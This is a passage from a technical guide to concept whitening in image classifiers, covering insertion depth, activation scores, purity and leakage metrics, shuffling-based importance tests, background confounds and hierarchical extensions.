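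Depth had a similar effect on concepts that aren't objects. Chen and colleagues trained one group of axes for weather ("cold", "moist/damp" and "warm") and another for materials ("metal", "rubber/plastic" and "wood"). The top images in layer 2 seemed to share simple colours and textures, while those in layer 16 seemed to fit the concepts.

Purity is stronger evidence than a few top images. It also rose with depth, from 0.818 in layer 2 to 0.993 in layer 16 for "airplane", and from 0.692 to 0.906 for "bed". The 0.818 for "airplane" is surprisingly high for an axis that seems to respond to white or grey objects on blue, probably because few of the other 79 kinds of objects appear against a blue sky.

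A late layer is therefore the better choice if people are going to read an axis as "airplane". In *Multi-Granularity Concept Whitening for Neural Network Interpretability*, Barton, Le and colleagues also found the highest purity in later layers. An early layer is more useful for finding which simple properties distinguish pictures of airplanes.

### Following one image across depths

Chen and colleagues also put the module in progressively deeper layers and tracked how individual images moved between the "bed" and "airplane" axes. Most images have values near zero on both axes because they show neither concept, so the researchers plotted percentile ranks instead of values. A point at (0.7, 0.1) is at the 70th percentile on the first axis and the 10th on the second.

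In the early layers, an image of a blue bed ranked higher on the "airplane" axis than on the "bed" axis, since blue is typical of airplane pictures and bedrooms usually have warm colours. In deeper layers, it moved up on the "bed" axis and down on the "airplane" axis. A picture of a sunset ranked high on the "bed" axis and low on the "airplane" axis in layer 2 because of its warm colours. In deeper layers, it moved down on the "bed" axis and up on the "airplane" axis, perhaps because the network uses skies to detect airplanes.

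The sunset can rank high on the airplane axis even if the network doesn't confuse it with an airplane. Suppose 10 of 1,000 validation images show airplanes and the axis ranks all ten first. The axis then separates airplanes from everything else perfectly, but a sunset in eleventh place is still at about the 99th percentile.

Each point in the plots comes from a separately trained network with the module in a different layer, although the plots look like the path of one image through one network. For their comparison of 14 concepts in eight layers, for example, Chen and colleagues trained 16 networks, each with seven concepts. The networks started from pretrained weights and were trained for only one more pass over the data, so the module's depth probably accounts for most of their differences. But the bed and the sunset are two chosen examples, and other images may move less neatly.

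Early axes also need cautious interpretation, because the rotation finds a direction in which the concept images stand out, whether or not the original network used it. Suppose an early layer has two whitened coordinates, one for blue and one for long pale edges, and airplane images average 2 on the first and 0.5 on the second. The best "airplane" axis then has weights of about 0.97 for blue and 0.24 for edges, but the original network could still have recognized airplanes from the edges alone. If the concept images had shown airplanes parked on grass, the same layer might have produced a "green" axis.

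An axis in an early layer therefore shows which simple property is the best proxy for a concept in the chosen images. To test whether the network uses that property, researchers have to change it and see whether the network's output changes, as in the earlier experiments on texture and shape.

### The activation score

Chen and colleagues compared four ways of turning an axis's feature map into a single score: the mean of the map, its maximum, the mean of its positive values, and the mean after max pooling (max-pool-mean). They used the score to train the rotation and to measure purity.

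Two 4×4 feature maps show how the scores differ. The first has the value 1 everywhere, like a faint texture that fills the image. The second has the value 8 at one position and −1 at the other 15, like a small object.

| Score | Faint texture | Small object |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1 | −0.44 |
| Maximum | 1 | 8 |
| Mean of positive values | 1 | 8 |
| Max-pool-mean, 2×2 windows | 1 | 1.25 |

The plain mean ranks the texture above the object because the 15 negative values cancel the strong response. The maximum ranks the object far higher, but it would do the same if the 8 were a stray response to noise. Max-pool-mean also ranks the object higher, but by a smaller margin.

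Max-pool-mean adapts to depth because later feature maps are smaller. In ResNet-18, a map has 56×56 values in layer 2 and 7×7 in layer 16. With 3×3 windows at stride 3, for example, the score averages 324 maxima in layer 2, so it behaves much like a mean. In layer 16 it averages only four, so it behaves more like a maximum.

Chen and colleagues obtained these purities:

| Concept and layer | Mean | Maximum | Mean of positive values | Max-pool-mean |
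|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane, layer 2 | 0.820 | 0.716 | 0.798 | 0.818 |
| Airplane, layer 16 | 0.981 | 0.992 | 0.992 | 0.993 |
| Bed, layer 2 | 0.687 | 0.589 | 0.614 | 0.692 |
| Bed, layer 16 | 0.853 | 0.904 | 0.924 | 0.906 |
| Person, layer 2 | 0.714 | 0.759 | 0.757 | 0.757 |
| Person, layer 16 | 0.918 | 0.969 | 0.968 | 0.966 |

The maximum does badly in layer 2 for "airplane" and "bed", and the mean has the lowest purity in layer 16 for all three concepts. Max-pool-mean is never more than 0.018 below the best score, so it is a sensible default, although the mean of positive values scores higher for "bed" in layer 16 (0.924). With only three concepts, differences of a few thousandths are too small to matter.

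The choice of score also changes what an early axis appears to mean. In layer 2, the top "bed" images had warm colours with the mean or max-pool-mean, but seemed to share boundaries between colours with the maximum. The top "person" images showed dense textures with the mean, and dark backgrounds with vertical lights with max-pool-mean. The layer and the concept images were the same each time, so none of these properties is *the* early form of "bed" or "person". Anyone describing an early axis should try at least two scores and report all the results.

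The network's later layers receive the whole feature map, not the score, and the map can contain information that the score leaves out. *Towards Robust Metrics for Concept Representation Evaluation* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues, 2023) therefore evaluated concept whitening with both max-pool-mean and full maps.

### Which concepts, and how many

A layer can't have more concept axes than units. In ResNet-18 this limits layer 2 to 64 concepts and layer 16 to 512, but the practical limit is probably much lower. Chen and colleagues trained at most nine concepts at once when they tested how the number of concepts affects classification accuracy, and they didn't measure purity in that test.

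Barton and colleagues describe concept whitening as sensitive to the number of concepts. They trained it in a ResNet-18 for bird species, using 36 attributes of body parts, such as the colour of the nape. At the seventh of eight insertion points, the mean purity was only 0.670. The number of concepts may not be the only reason for the low purity. A "green nape" axis has to rank its images above those of other parts of similar birds, which is harder than telling an airplane from a pizza.

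Concepts that often occur together are also harder to separate. *Concept Correlation and Its Effects on Concept Based Models* (Heidemann, 2023) found in experiments with synthetic 3D shapes that models are more likely to confuse highly correlated concepts. Similar appearance alone may matter less. When Chen and colleagues trained "bus" and "car" together with five other concepts, the network distinguished "bus" from "car" in both early and late layers.

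That result suggests a remedy when an axis also responds to images that resemble its concept. The concept objective contains no negative examples, so it can't directly penalize the "airplane" axis for responding to kites. But one can add kites as a concept with its own axis. Because the two axes must be perpendicular, optimizing the rotation then favors directions that distinguish the two kinds of images.

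Aligning even two concepts can be difficult in a small network. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) used Chen and colleagues' code to replace the last batch normalization in a five-layer CNN for handwritten digits. That layer had eight units, and they aligned one axis with the digit 1 and another with the digit 2. The correlations between axes fell early in training, but in most runs only one of the two axes reached a high purity (above 0.8), and the other did not improve.

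With only eight units, the layer may not have had enough suitable features for both digits. The objective may also have contributed, because it sums the concepts' average scores. Scores of 3.0 and 0.2 give a higher total than 1.5 and 1.5, so one very good axis can make up for a poor one. Users should therefore check the purity of each axis separately rather than rely on the average.

Choosing concepts also requires knowing in advance what might matter. *Interpretable Deep Neural Networks Part 3*, an independent walkthrough of the method, lists this as a possible limitation, since without expert knowledge or suitable images there is nothing to align. The choice often depends on which labels are available. For the skin lesions, Chen and colleagues used "age under 20" and "size of at least 10 mm" because the dataset already contained this information.

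Axes without an assigned concept can suggest which concepts to add. In the skin-lesion network, the axis that contributed most to the diagnosis had no concept. Chen and colleagues masked parts of its top images and found that it seemed to depend on the lesions' borders more consistently than the six other axes they examined did. An irregular border is a known warning sign of melanoma, so they propose it as a future concept. The dataset has no label for irregular borders, so a physician would first have to label the images.

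### Preparing the concept images

A photograph labelled "person" may also contain a bed, a book and a window. The rotation uses everything in the image, so Chen and colleagues cropped each MS COCO photograph to the box around the object. For general properties such as "cold" or "wood", they used scene photographs from the SUN Attribute Database and kept only those where all three raters agreed on the property.

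Barton and colleagues cropped their images in the same way and enlarged each crop to the network's normal input size. In preliminary tests on one model, they also tried redaction, which hides parts of the image instead of cutting them off. It produced lower purity than cropping, so they continued with crops.

Cropping has the drawback of changing an object's scale. If a beak is 30 pixels wide, enlarging it to 224 pixels makes it about 7.5 times as wide. A 19-pixel receptive field in layer 2 then spans only about 2.5 pixels of the original beak, whereas in the main dataset it would span almost two thirds of the beak's width. An axis in an early layer could therefore learn the smooth colours of enlarged beaks and fail to respond to beaks of normal size. Comparing the axis's values for the same objects in cropped and uncropped images would show whether this has happened.

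Even a tight box can contain a lot of background. An airplane flying diagonally might fill only a fifth of its box, with sky in the rest. Barton and colleagues found this kind of problem on an axis for green napes, where several of the top images showed birds in front of green leaves. They attribute it to noise in the annotations. Collecting images of the concept against varied backgrounds, such as airplanes on runways, in hangars and against grey clouds, can reduce the background's influence. The test images should also include other things against the same background, such as kites and birds in a blue sky.

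A different problem arises when the main dataset has no images of a concept. Chen and colleagues explain that the concept's axis can then respond to similar things. The top Places365 images for "bench" showed slats and wood textures, and those for "umbrella" showed tents. These results alone don't show that the axes are bad, because the top images can't include an umbrella if the dataset has none. Purity on MS COCO images that the rotation hasn't seen is a fairer test. But if umbrellas never occur in the main images, a high value on the "umbrella" axis will usually mean that the photograph shows something else.

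### Training and accuracy

As the previous section showed, adding the module to a pretrained network and training for one more pass over Places365 hardly changed average accuracy, but there were small differences depending on the layer where the module was inserted. ResNet-18 had an accuracy of 54.5% without the module. With it, accuracy was 53.9% or 54.0% for layers 2 to 12, 53.7% for layer 14 and 53.5% for layer 16. Accuracy was therefore one percentage point lower with the module in layer 16, where the purity of all three concepts was much higher than in layer 2. The 50-layer ResNet started at 54.7%, and its accuracy was 55.2–55.3% with the module in layers 2 to 14 and 54.6–54.8% in layers 17 to 47. The gain in the early layers may come from the extra training pass. Accuracy varied between layers by at most 0.3 points in VGG-16 and 0.1 in DenseNet.

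The number of concepts had little effect on accuracy either. When Chen and colleagues increased it from three to nine in ResNet-18, accuracy fell by less than 0.5 points, averaged over three random groups of concepts and different layers. Each network had a single module, so these results don't show the effect of replacing several layers at once.

A single pass may not be enough for a small dataset, because the rotation changes only once every 20 batches. With batches of 64 images, one pass over Places365 provides about 28,000 batches and 1,400 rotation updates. The skin-lesion dataset has about 7,200 training images, or 113 batches and only five updates per pass. Barton and colleagues trained their networks for 200 passes and kept the version with the best validation accuracy. Purity may be highest at a different point in training, so it makes sense to record both accuracy and purity.

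*torch_concepts.nn.ConceptWhitening*, a recent implementation in the PyTorch Concepts library, runs the concept step in evaluation mode. In this mode, the module whitens the concept images with its running averages but doesn't update those averages, because, according to the documentation, the concept images would distort them.

Evaluation mode is also necessary for the alignment. In training mode, the module subtracts the mean of the current batch. If the batch contains only airplanes, their average after whitening is zero in every direction. A plain-mean score then provides no information about where airplanes lie, so it can't be used to choose the rotation.

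The library runs five whitening iterations by default. As the previous section showed, this only partly whitens a wide layer, so a layer with 512 units may need more.

The following table lists common problems. Most of the remedies follow from how the method works and have less support from controlled tests.

| Symptom | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Top images share a colour or texture but not the concept | The insertion layer is too early | Move the module to a later layer |
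| An early axis seems to change its meaning with the score | Mean and maximum favour different properties | Use max-pool-mean, and report the results of other scores |
| One axis is pure and another is not | Too few suitable features, overlapping concepts, or a total dominated by one concept | Use a wider or later layer, train fewer concepts, repeat the run |
| The axis responds to the background | The concept images share a background | Crop more tightly, vary the backgrounds, give the rival concept its own axis |
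| Top images show only similar objects | The main dataset lacks the concept | Measure purity on new concept images, or add the concept to the main dataset |
| No axis aligns with its concept | The concept step runs in training mode, or there are too few rotation updates | Switch to evaluation mode, train for more passes |
| Axes remain correlated | Too few whitening iterations | Increase the iterations and watch test accuracy |
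| Accuracy falls by clearly more than one point | Too little training after the replacement, or batches too small to estimate the covariance | Start from pretrained weights, train longer, use larger batches |

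## Checking that an axis carries its concept

Suppose an "airplane" axis has a purity of 0.99. It is tempting to conclude that the layer keeps its information about airplanes on this axis, that the classifier uses the axis to recognize airfields, and that the axis responds to airplanes and not to the sky behind them. A purity score doesn't support any of these conclusions, because each claim needs its own test:

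| Claim | Test | Evidence against the claim |
|---|---|---|
| The axis ranks images of its concept first | Measure purity on new images | Many other images score as high |
| Other axes do not carry the concept | Remove the axis and train a probe on the rest | The probe still detects the concept |
| The classifier uses the axis | Shuffle the axis's values between images | The loss hardly changes |
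| The axis responds to the concept itself | Change the background, mask parts of the image, try unusual combinations | The value depends on what accompanies the concept |

### Purity compared with other methods

Chen and colleagues measured purity for 14 randomly chosen MS COCO concepts in eight layers of ResNet-18. They compared the axes of concept whitening (CW) with three kinds of directions from an ordinary network: concept vectors fitted as in TCAV, vectors from Interpretable Basis Decomposition, and the single filter with the highest purity for each concept. The CW axes were generally purer, though not for every concept in every layer.

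The comparison with single filters is convincing because they mostly did worse even though the best of up to 512 was chosen separately for each concept, which gives them an advantage.

The comparison with fitted vectors is less fair. Chen and colleagues fitted each vector to distinguish cropped images of one object from random images of whole scenes in the main dataset, then tested it against crops of the 79 other objects. A classifier can distinguish a cropped airplane from a scene by a feature most crops share, such as one large object filling the frame, but that feature doesn't help distinguish the airplane from other cropped objects. CW learned seven concepts at once on perpendicular axes, which favours directions that distinguish the concepts from each other. Fitting the vectors with other objects as negative examples would show how much of CW's advantage remains.

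The error bars also leave out variation between training runs. They show only how purity differs between five parts of the test set. Variation between runs can matter, since most runs of the small digit network described earlier produced only one pure axis out of two.

### Similarity and correlation

To find out whether CW separates concepts from each other, Chen and colleagues compared activation vectors for seven concepts in layer 16. The similarity d(p, q) of two concepts is the average cosine over all pairs of an image of p and an image of q. They divided it by the similarity within each concept:

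ratio = d(p, q) / √(d(p, p) × d(q, q))

If the average cosine is 0.8 among airplane images, 0.8 among boat images, and 0.6 between airplane and boat images, the ratio is 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. A ratio near 1 means that images of different concepts are almost as similar as images of the same concept.

| Network | Average similarity between concepts | Average ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.74 | 0.94 |
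| Standard, with an auxiliary concept loss | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| With CW | 0.05 | 0.35 |

The auxiliary loss trained some of the axes to classify the concepts. It lowered the ratio only a little, so a layer can distinguish concepts well without placing them in perpendicular directions. Chen and colleagues conclude that whitening is crucial for pure concepts.

For CW, dividing 0.05 by 0.35 gives a rough similarity within a concept of only 0.14, compared with 0.79 in the standard network, so even two airplane images have nearly perpendicular vectors under CW. These cosines depend on all 512 axes, so they describe the whole layer better than they describe the "airplane" axis. Part of the high similarity in the standard network may come from the shift that batch normalization learns, because any offset shared by all images raises every cosine.

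Chen and colleagues also calculated the correlation between every pair of axes on test images. Many pairs were strongly correlated under batch normalization, while almost all correlations were near zero under CW, in both early and late layers. This confirms that the whitening still works on new images. It is little evidence that the axes carry their concepts, because whitening would remove these correlations whichever way the axes pointed.

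### Why uncorrelated axes can share a concept

Two axes can have no correlation and still carry the same information, as in this example with four images:

| Image | "Airplane" axis | Another axis |
|---|---|---|
| Airplane flying left | 2 | −2 |
| Airplane flying right | 2 | 2 |
| Bed | 0 | 0 |
| Pizza | 0 | 0 |

The correlation between the two axes is zero. The "airplane" axis has a purity of 1, while the other axis has a purity of 0.5 for airplanes, no better than guessing. But the value on this second axis is far from zero only for airplanes, so a simple non-linear rule can detect every airplane from this second axis alone.

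Feature maps can also contain information that the purity score leaves out. Two maps with the same score can have high values in different places, and those locations may reveal what the image shows.

Mahinpei and colleagues tested this in their digit network, which classified digits from 1 to 6 by whether they were less than 4. The network had axes for "1" and "2" but none for "3". They chose a run that passed the checks Chen and colleagues had used, with low correlations, low similarity between concepts and a purity above 0.9 on both axes. They then trained a small convolutional network to detect "1", "2" and "3" from the feature map of a single axis. It detected each digit with over 95% accuracy from any of the eight axes.

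This contradicts Chen and colleagues' view that pure axes allow a concept's signal to be concentrated on its own axis. However, the figure is less extreme than it looks, because if all six digits are equally common, always answering "not a 1" is right 83% of the time. A feature map of a digit can also resemble a small picture of it, which makes the digit easy to recover. The experiment shows that CW does not prevent shared information, but Mahinpei and colleagues give no result for the same network without CW, so we can't tell whether CW reduces the amount shared.

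An axis that carries several concepts is a different problem from a concept that is spread over several axes. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) tested several methods for extracting concepts from networks and found that most of the extracted features captured only one concept, but most concepts were spread over several features. Similarly, an "airplane" axis could contain only information about airplanes while other axes also contain some of that information.

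### Removing the axis

The direct way to find out is to remove the axis and see whether the concept can still be decoded:

1. Train a small non-linear probe to detect the concept from the feature maps of all axes, and measure its AUC on new images.
2. Train the same kind of probe on the concept's axis alone.
3. Set that axis to zero for every image and train a new probe on the remaining axes.
4. Repeat the third step with a randomly chosen axis removed instead.

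If a probe for airplanes has an AUC of 0.99 with all axes, 0.98 with the "airplane" axis alone and 0.52 without it, nearly all the information about airplanes that the probe can use is on that axis. If the AUC without the axis is instead 0.97, the axis is still a convenient place to read the concept, but later layers can get the same information from the other axes.

The new probe has to be trained from scratch after the axis is removed. An old probe might fail simply because it had learned to depend on that axis.

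A linear probe can also be too weak. With a single concept and a plain-mean score, the best CW axis points along the concept's whitened mean, so the concept's average on every other axis is zero, the same as for the main images. Logistic regression, a common linear probe, would give all those other axes a weight of zero when separating the concept's images from the main images, even if one of those axes followed the pattern in the table above.

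With several concepts, even a linear probe may still detect a concept after its axis is removed. In the earlier two-unit example, airplanes averaged 1.64 on their own axis and 0.45 on the "boat" axis. If values are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the "airplane" axis separates airplanes from average images with an AUC of 0.88. With that axis removed, the "boat" axis still separates them with an AUC of 0.62.

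A probe can predict a concept even when the representation doesn't encode it. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) tested probes on a representation that lacked the concept. Their accuracy was about 50% when the concept was unrelated to the main label, but it rose as the two became more correlated, because the probes used the main label's features. Similarly, a probe for airplanes could rely on the "sky" axis, so the test images should include airplanes without sky and sky without airplanes, in equal proportions.

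Chen and colleagues did not run this test, so their results leave open how much information about a concept lies outside its axis.

### Independent measures of impurity

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues developed two scores that address the same problem and applied them to CW. The oracle impurity score (OIS) starts with a table of AUCs. Each entry shows how well a small neural network can predict concept j from the representation of concept i. A second table shows how well the true label of concept i predicts concept j. If P and T are these tables and k is the number of concepts,

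OIS = (2/k) × √(sum of the squared differences between P and T)

For two unrelated concepts, T has 1 on the diagonal and 0.5 elsewhere. Suppose the "airplane" axis predicts airplanes with an AUC of 0.95 and beds with 0.7, and the "bed" axis predicts beds with 0.9 and airplanes with 0.6. The differences from T are −0.05, 0.2, −0.1 and 0.1, and the OIS is √0.0625 = 0.25. A score of 0 means each axis is exactly as informative as its concept's true label. Because the score compares the axes with true labels, it doesn't penalize an "airplane" axis for predicting sky if airplanes and sky occur together.

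The niche impurity score (NIS) is closer to the removal test. For each concept, it leaves out all axes whose correlation with the concept exceeds a threshold and measures how well a classifier predicts the concept from the remaining axes. The score is the classifier's AUC, averaged over all concepts and over thresholds from 0 to 1.

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues tested these scores on a synthetic example. They represented each of five concepts by a number between 0.95 and 1 if it was present and between 0 and 0.05 if it was absent. In an impure version, they divided each range into 16 parts and used the exact position to encode which of the other four concepts were present. Purity as measured by ranking is perfect in both versions, since every value for "present" is higher than every value for "absent". The OIS rose from 4.7% in the pure version to 22.6% in the impure one, and the NIS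 rose from 66.3% to 72.4%.

An NIS of 0.5 is a suitable baseline only for unrelated concepts, because the score includes no comparison with the true labels. The pure version above scored well over 0.5, probably because its five concepts were correlated. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026), which still uses both scores, describes an NIS of 0.5 as showing no impurity.

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues found that CW's OIS, averaged over five training runs, was at least as high as that of unsupervised methods. They had expected training with concept labels to produce purer representations. Using whole feature maps instead of max-pool-mean scores made CW's representations even less pure.

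The choice of data may have put CW at a disadvantage. One dataset contains simple shapes, and two of its five concepts are whether the shape is in the left or right half of the picture and whether it is in the upper or lower half. Max-pool-mean discards most information about position, so a CW axis can hardly represent these concepts, and the OIS counts missing information as well as extra information. With whole maps, almost any axis that responds to the shape also shows where it is. This explanation is less convincing for the images of 3D scenes, where half the concepts are colours.

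The disagreement with Chen and colleagues is therefore partly about what purity means. They showed that CW axes rank images well, and neither independent study disproves that. The two studies show that an axis can rank images well and still carry substantial information about other concepts. Both studies used small networks and synthetic images or digits, so how much of this information an axis carries in a large network for photographs is still unknown.

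### Recent work on leakage

Since 2025, researchers have mostly called impurity "leakage", and have discussed it mainly in concept bottleneck models, which predict concepts and then predict the label from them. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) calls a representation sufficient if it retains all the information about its concept, and minimal if it contains nothing else. Purity is evidence that an axis retains enough information to recognize its concept, but not that the axis is minimal.

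*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) separates information about other concepts from information about the label. An axis leaks label information if

I(axis; label) > I(concept; label)

where I is mutual information. For example, *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) describes a model that had to predict whether a person was male and encoded the name of a basketball team in its "young" concept. Such leakage helps the model predict the label, so it is hard to notice from accuracy. The same work measures it by starting with the concepts least correlated with the label and checking whether the learned versions predict the label better than the true ones do.

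Leakage can also occur through a bypass, where the classifier receives information about the image other than the concepts. CW has a large bypass by this definition. In a layer with 512 axes and seven concepts, the later layers also receive the 505 axes without a concept. CW's small effect on accuracy is therefore not evidence that the classifier uses the concept axes.

A low leakage score doesn't show this either. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) calculated two leakage measures for four kinds of concept bottleneck models, but not for CW. One model scored almost zero on both because it predicts the label from the image instead of from its concepts.

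The choice of probe can affect all these scores. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues found that their scores were stable once the probes had a moderate number of units. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) found that the choice of classifier affected the stability of its measure, which was tested mainly on synthetic data. It is safer to use at least two kinds of probe and report the results from each.

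### Whether the classifier uses the axis

To test whether a classifier uses an axis, Chen and colleagues randomly exchanged the axis's values between test images and left all other axes unchanged. Concept importance is the resulting loss divided by the original loss:

importance = loss after shuffling / original loss

If shuffling the "airplane" axis raises the loss for "airfield" from 0.40 to 0.60, the importance is 0.60/0.40 = 1.5. An importance of 1 means that shuffling makes no difference. A rise from 0.04 to 0.06 also gives 1.5, so the two losses should be reported along with the ratio.

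With CW in layer 16, "airplane" was important for the class "airfield", and "book" was important for "library". Concepts unrelated to a class, such as "airplane" for "bedroom", had an importance near 1. This is good evidence that the classifier uses these axes sensibly.

Shuffling gives misleading results when axes depend on each other. Suppose two axes are always both 0 or both 1, and the label equals their shared value. A classifier can use the first axis, the second or their average and give the same answers on real images. Shuffling the first axis greatly lowers accuracy if the classifier uses only that axis, but has no effect if it uses only the second, even though the data are the same. Shuffling also creates the combinations (0, 1) and (1, 0), which never occur in real images, so the classifier's answers to them can be arbitrary.

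*Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) warns that this makes shuffling misleading for flexible models with correlated inputs. In *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) go further and call unrestricted shuffling flawed. Their examples of impossible data include retired children. Cynthia Rudin co-authored both the 2026 paper and the CW paper.

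One of their remedies is to predict each input from the others, shuffle only the prediction errors, and add them back to the predictions. They first convert all values to a normal distribution, which keeps the new values within the observed range. If a Gaussian copula describes how the inputs depend on each other, the shuffled data provably have the same joint distribution as the original data.

Restricted shuffling, however, measures only what an axis adds to the others, not whether the classifier uses it. In the example with two identical axes, each one perfectly predicts the other, so there are no errors to shuffle and both axes get an importance of 1. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) criticizes conditional shuffling for underestimating correlated inputs in this way.

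CW reduces the problem by removing linear correlations, but it doesn't remove every dependence. In the table of airplanes, beds and pizzas, shuffling the "airplane" axis could combine a value of 2 with a 0 on the other axis, which never happens in the original images. Comparing ordinary and restricted shuffling would show how much this matters, but predicting one axis from 511 others requires many images.

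The classifier's weights are no substitute for these tests. In Mahinpei and colleagues' digit network, the final weight was 0.874 for the axis aligned with "1" and 0.056 for the one aligned with "2", even though both digits matter equally for deciding whether a number is less than 4. The classifier may have hardly used the "2" axis because it could detect a 2 from other axes, so the small weight does not show that the digit 2 hardly matters. Likewise, a shuffling importance near 1 for an axis does not mean that its concept is unimportant.

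### The concept or what accompanies it

An axis can pass all the tests so far and still respond to something that usually appears with its concept. Suppose an "airplane" axis has these average values:

| | Blue sky | Grey tarmac |
|---|---|---|
| Airplane | 2.4 | 0.9 |
| No airplane | 1.6 | 0.1 |

On an axis meant to represent airplanes, an airplane raises the value by 0.8 and blue sky raises it by 1.5. If the test set contains only airplanes in the sky and other objects without sky, the axis appears to detect airplanes well, because the first group scores 2.4 and the second scores 0.1. Testing all four combinations of airplane and sky shows that an empty sky scores 1.6, higher than the 0.9 for an airplane on the ground.

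Researchers can fill in such a table by cutting out objects and pasting them onto different backgrounds. Pasting leaves artificial edges, so they should also paste some objects back onto backgrounds like their original ones. If the value falls for these images too, the edges are part of the cause.

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues gave 75% of their training images a background shade that depended on the class. A concept bottleneck model trained on these images predicted concepts on ordinary backgrounds about as well as one trained without the shades, but it was much worse at predicting the class. Its higher impurity scores suggest that its concept values also encoded the background, which concept accuracy alone would not have revealed. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) describes a related failure in dashcam images, where concepts learned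 without labels captured the background but not red lights.

Masking the object is also a useful check, as the earlier results for the "person" and "book" axes showed, but those results came from the most activating images. A stricter test would use randomly chosen images of the concept and compare covering the object with covering an equally large piece of background.

Impurity scores can't replace such tests. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (2024) altered parts of images to check whether concept predictions depended only on the relevant region. In images with two objects, the OIS and NIS did not distinguish models that depended heavily on irrelevant regions from those that did not. Both scores compare concept values with labels on existing images, so they can't show how predictions change when part of an image is altered.

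A third test uses combinations that were missing from training. One can leave airplanes on the ground out of the concept images, align the axis, and check whether it ranks images of grounded airplanes above images of empty runways. If it doesn't, the axis probably learned the sky or some other feature of airplanes in flight. Without such combinations in the test set, an axis for "airplane" and an axis for "airplane in the sky" would give identical results.

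### The skin-lesion study

Chen and colleagues applied these tests to a practical problem, predicting whether a skin lesion is malignant. They trained a ResNet-18 on 80% of 9,058 images, with one axis for "age under 20" and another for "size of at least 10 mm". Balanced accuracy rose from 71.65% to 72.26% with CW, but this is not clear evidence of an improvement, because with about 1,800 test images each figure has a sampling error of roughly one percentage point.

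The "age" axis was purer than the directions found by other methods, while all methods did about equally well for "size". Many pairs of axes in the standard network had correlations near 1, perhaps because images of skin lesions look so similar. CW removed these correlations and made the two concepts easier to separate.

The importance of the "age" axis was about 1.0, so shuffling it made almost no difference. But the study doesn't show that the network ignores age, because other axes may contain information about it. Training a probe for age on the other axes would test this. The "size" axis was more important than about three quarters of the 512 axes, and Chen and colleagues note that physicians also consider size important.

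It also does not show that the "size" axis measures the lesion's physical size in millimetres. The axis could instead respond to how much of the picture the lesion fills, which also depends on the magnification. Comparing images of the same lesion at different magnifications would distinguish the two.

Axis 76, the unassigned axis that seemed to respond to the borders of lesions, had the highest importance of all 512. Chen and colleagues examined it for that reason, so part of its high score may be due to chance. Measuring its importance again on new images would check this. The interpretation that it responds to borders is a hypothesis based on ten top images. Researchers could test it by comparing the axis's values for lesions that have similar size and colour but differ in how regular their borders are.

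## Handling nested, correlated and weakly labelled concepts

Most of the concepts so far, such as "airplane", "bed" and "person", are different kinds of things, and each had its own set of cropped images. Concept whitening (CW) suits other concept sets less well. Concepts can be correlated, as airplanes usually appear with sky, or nested, as a hooked beak is a kind of beak. Labels can also be weak, as when a doctor's record lists several features of a skin lesion without marking where any of them is. CW also leaves most axes of a wide layer unnamed.

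### What uncorrelated axes rule out

Whitening leaves the axes uncorrelated over the main images. Suppose half of these images show sky, a fifth show airplanes, and every airplane has sky behind it. If each concept's axis had the value 1 for images that show the concept and 0 for all others, the two axes would have a correlation of 0.5. CW can't produce correlated axes, so at least one has to deviate from its concept. The same problem arises with "beak" and "hooked beak".

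CW only rules out axes that tend to rise together across the whole dataset, so a single image can still score high on two axes. For example, Chen and colleagues found that a picture of a person in bed had high values on both the "person" and "bed" axes.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this requirement may be too strong for concepts like "airplane" and "sky". They propose sorting concepts into general topics that are uncorrelated with each other, and allowing correlated axes within each topic. The correlations between four axes might then look like this:

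| | Airplane | Sky | Bed | Pillow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Sky | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Bed | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Pillow | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 1 |

CW sets every entry off the diagonal to zero. Here, only the entries between topics have to be zero, so each topic has its own subspace, perpendicular to the others.

Chen and colleagues did not test this proposal, and none of the three later extensions of CW implements it. All three still whiten the whole layer and keep all axes perpendicular to each other. They change which images, or which parts of an image, affect each axis.

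### Concepts that form a tree

Dai, Zhang and colleagues (2023) adapted CW to nested concepts in *Hierarchical Semantic Tree Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Classification*. They used 9,173 photographs of fruit, weeds and other agricultural objects in 21 classes, and the classes also served as the concepts. Some classes contain others. For example, "Apple" is the parent of the varieties Fuji, Golden and Melrose.

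In CW, the images of a concept count only towards that concept's own axis. Dai and colleagues also count them towards the axes of its children. If mⱼ is the average whitened vector for concept j, they maximize

Σⱼ [qⱼ · mⱼ + (1/Nⱼ) Σ꜀ q꜀ · mⱼ], subject to QᵀQ = I

where c runs over the Nⱼ children of concept j. Images of apples therefore have a weight of 1 on the "Apple" axis and 1/3 on the axis of each variety.

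The axes still can't all point towards apples, because they have to be perpendicular. If only the apple images mattered, the best axes would give the average apple vector a component of 87% of its length along the "Apple" axis and 29% along each of the three variety axes. The squares of these fractions add up to 1, so larger components along the variety axes would mean a smaller one along "Apple".

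The paper's pseudocode doesn't match this formula. It calculates the extra gradient for a child's axis from images of the child instead of the parent, which would not link the two. Anyone reproducing the method will need to check which version the code uses.

A second addition, the semantic constraint loss, deals with concepts at the same level of the tree. It has two parts, where d is the distance between the vectors of two images:

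- For two concepts with the same parent ("brothers"), the penalty is max(0, m₁ − d), which keeps their images at least m₁ apart.
- For a brother and a "cousin", whose parent is a brother of the concept's own parent, the penalty is max(0, d(image, brother) − d(image, cousin) + m₂). This keeps brothers closer than cousins by at least m₂.

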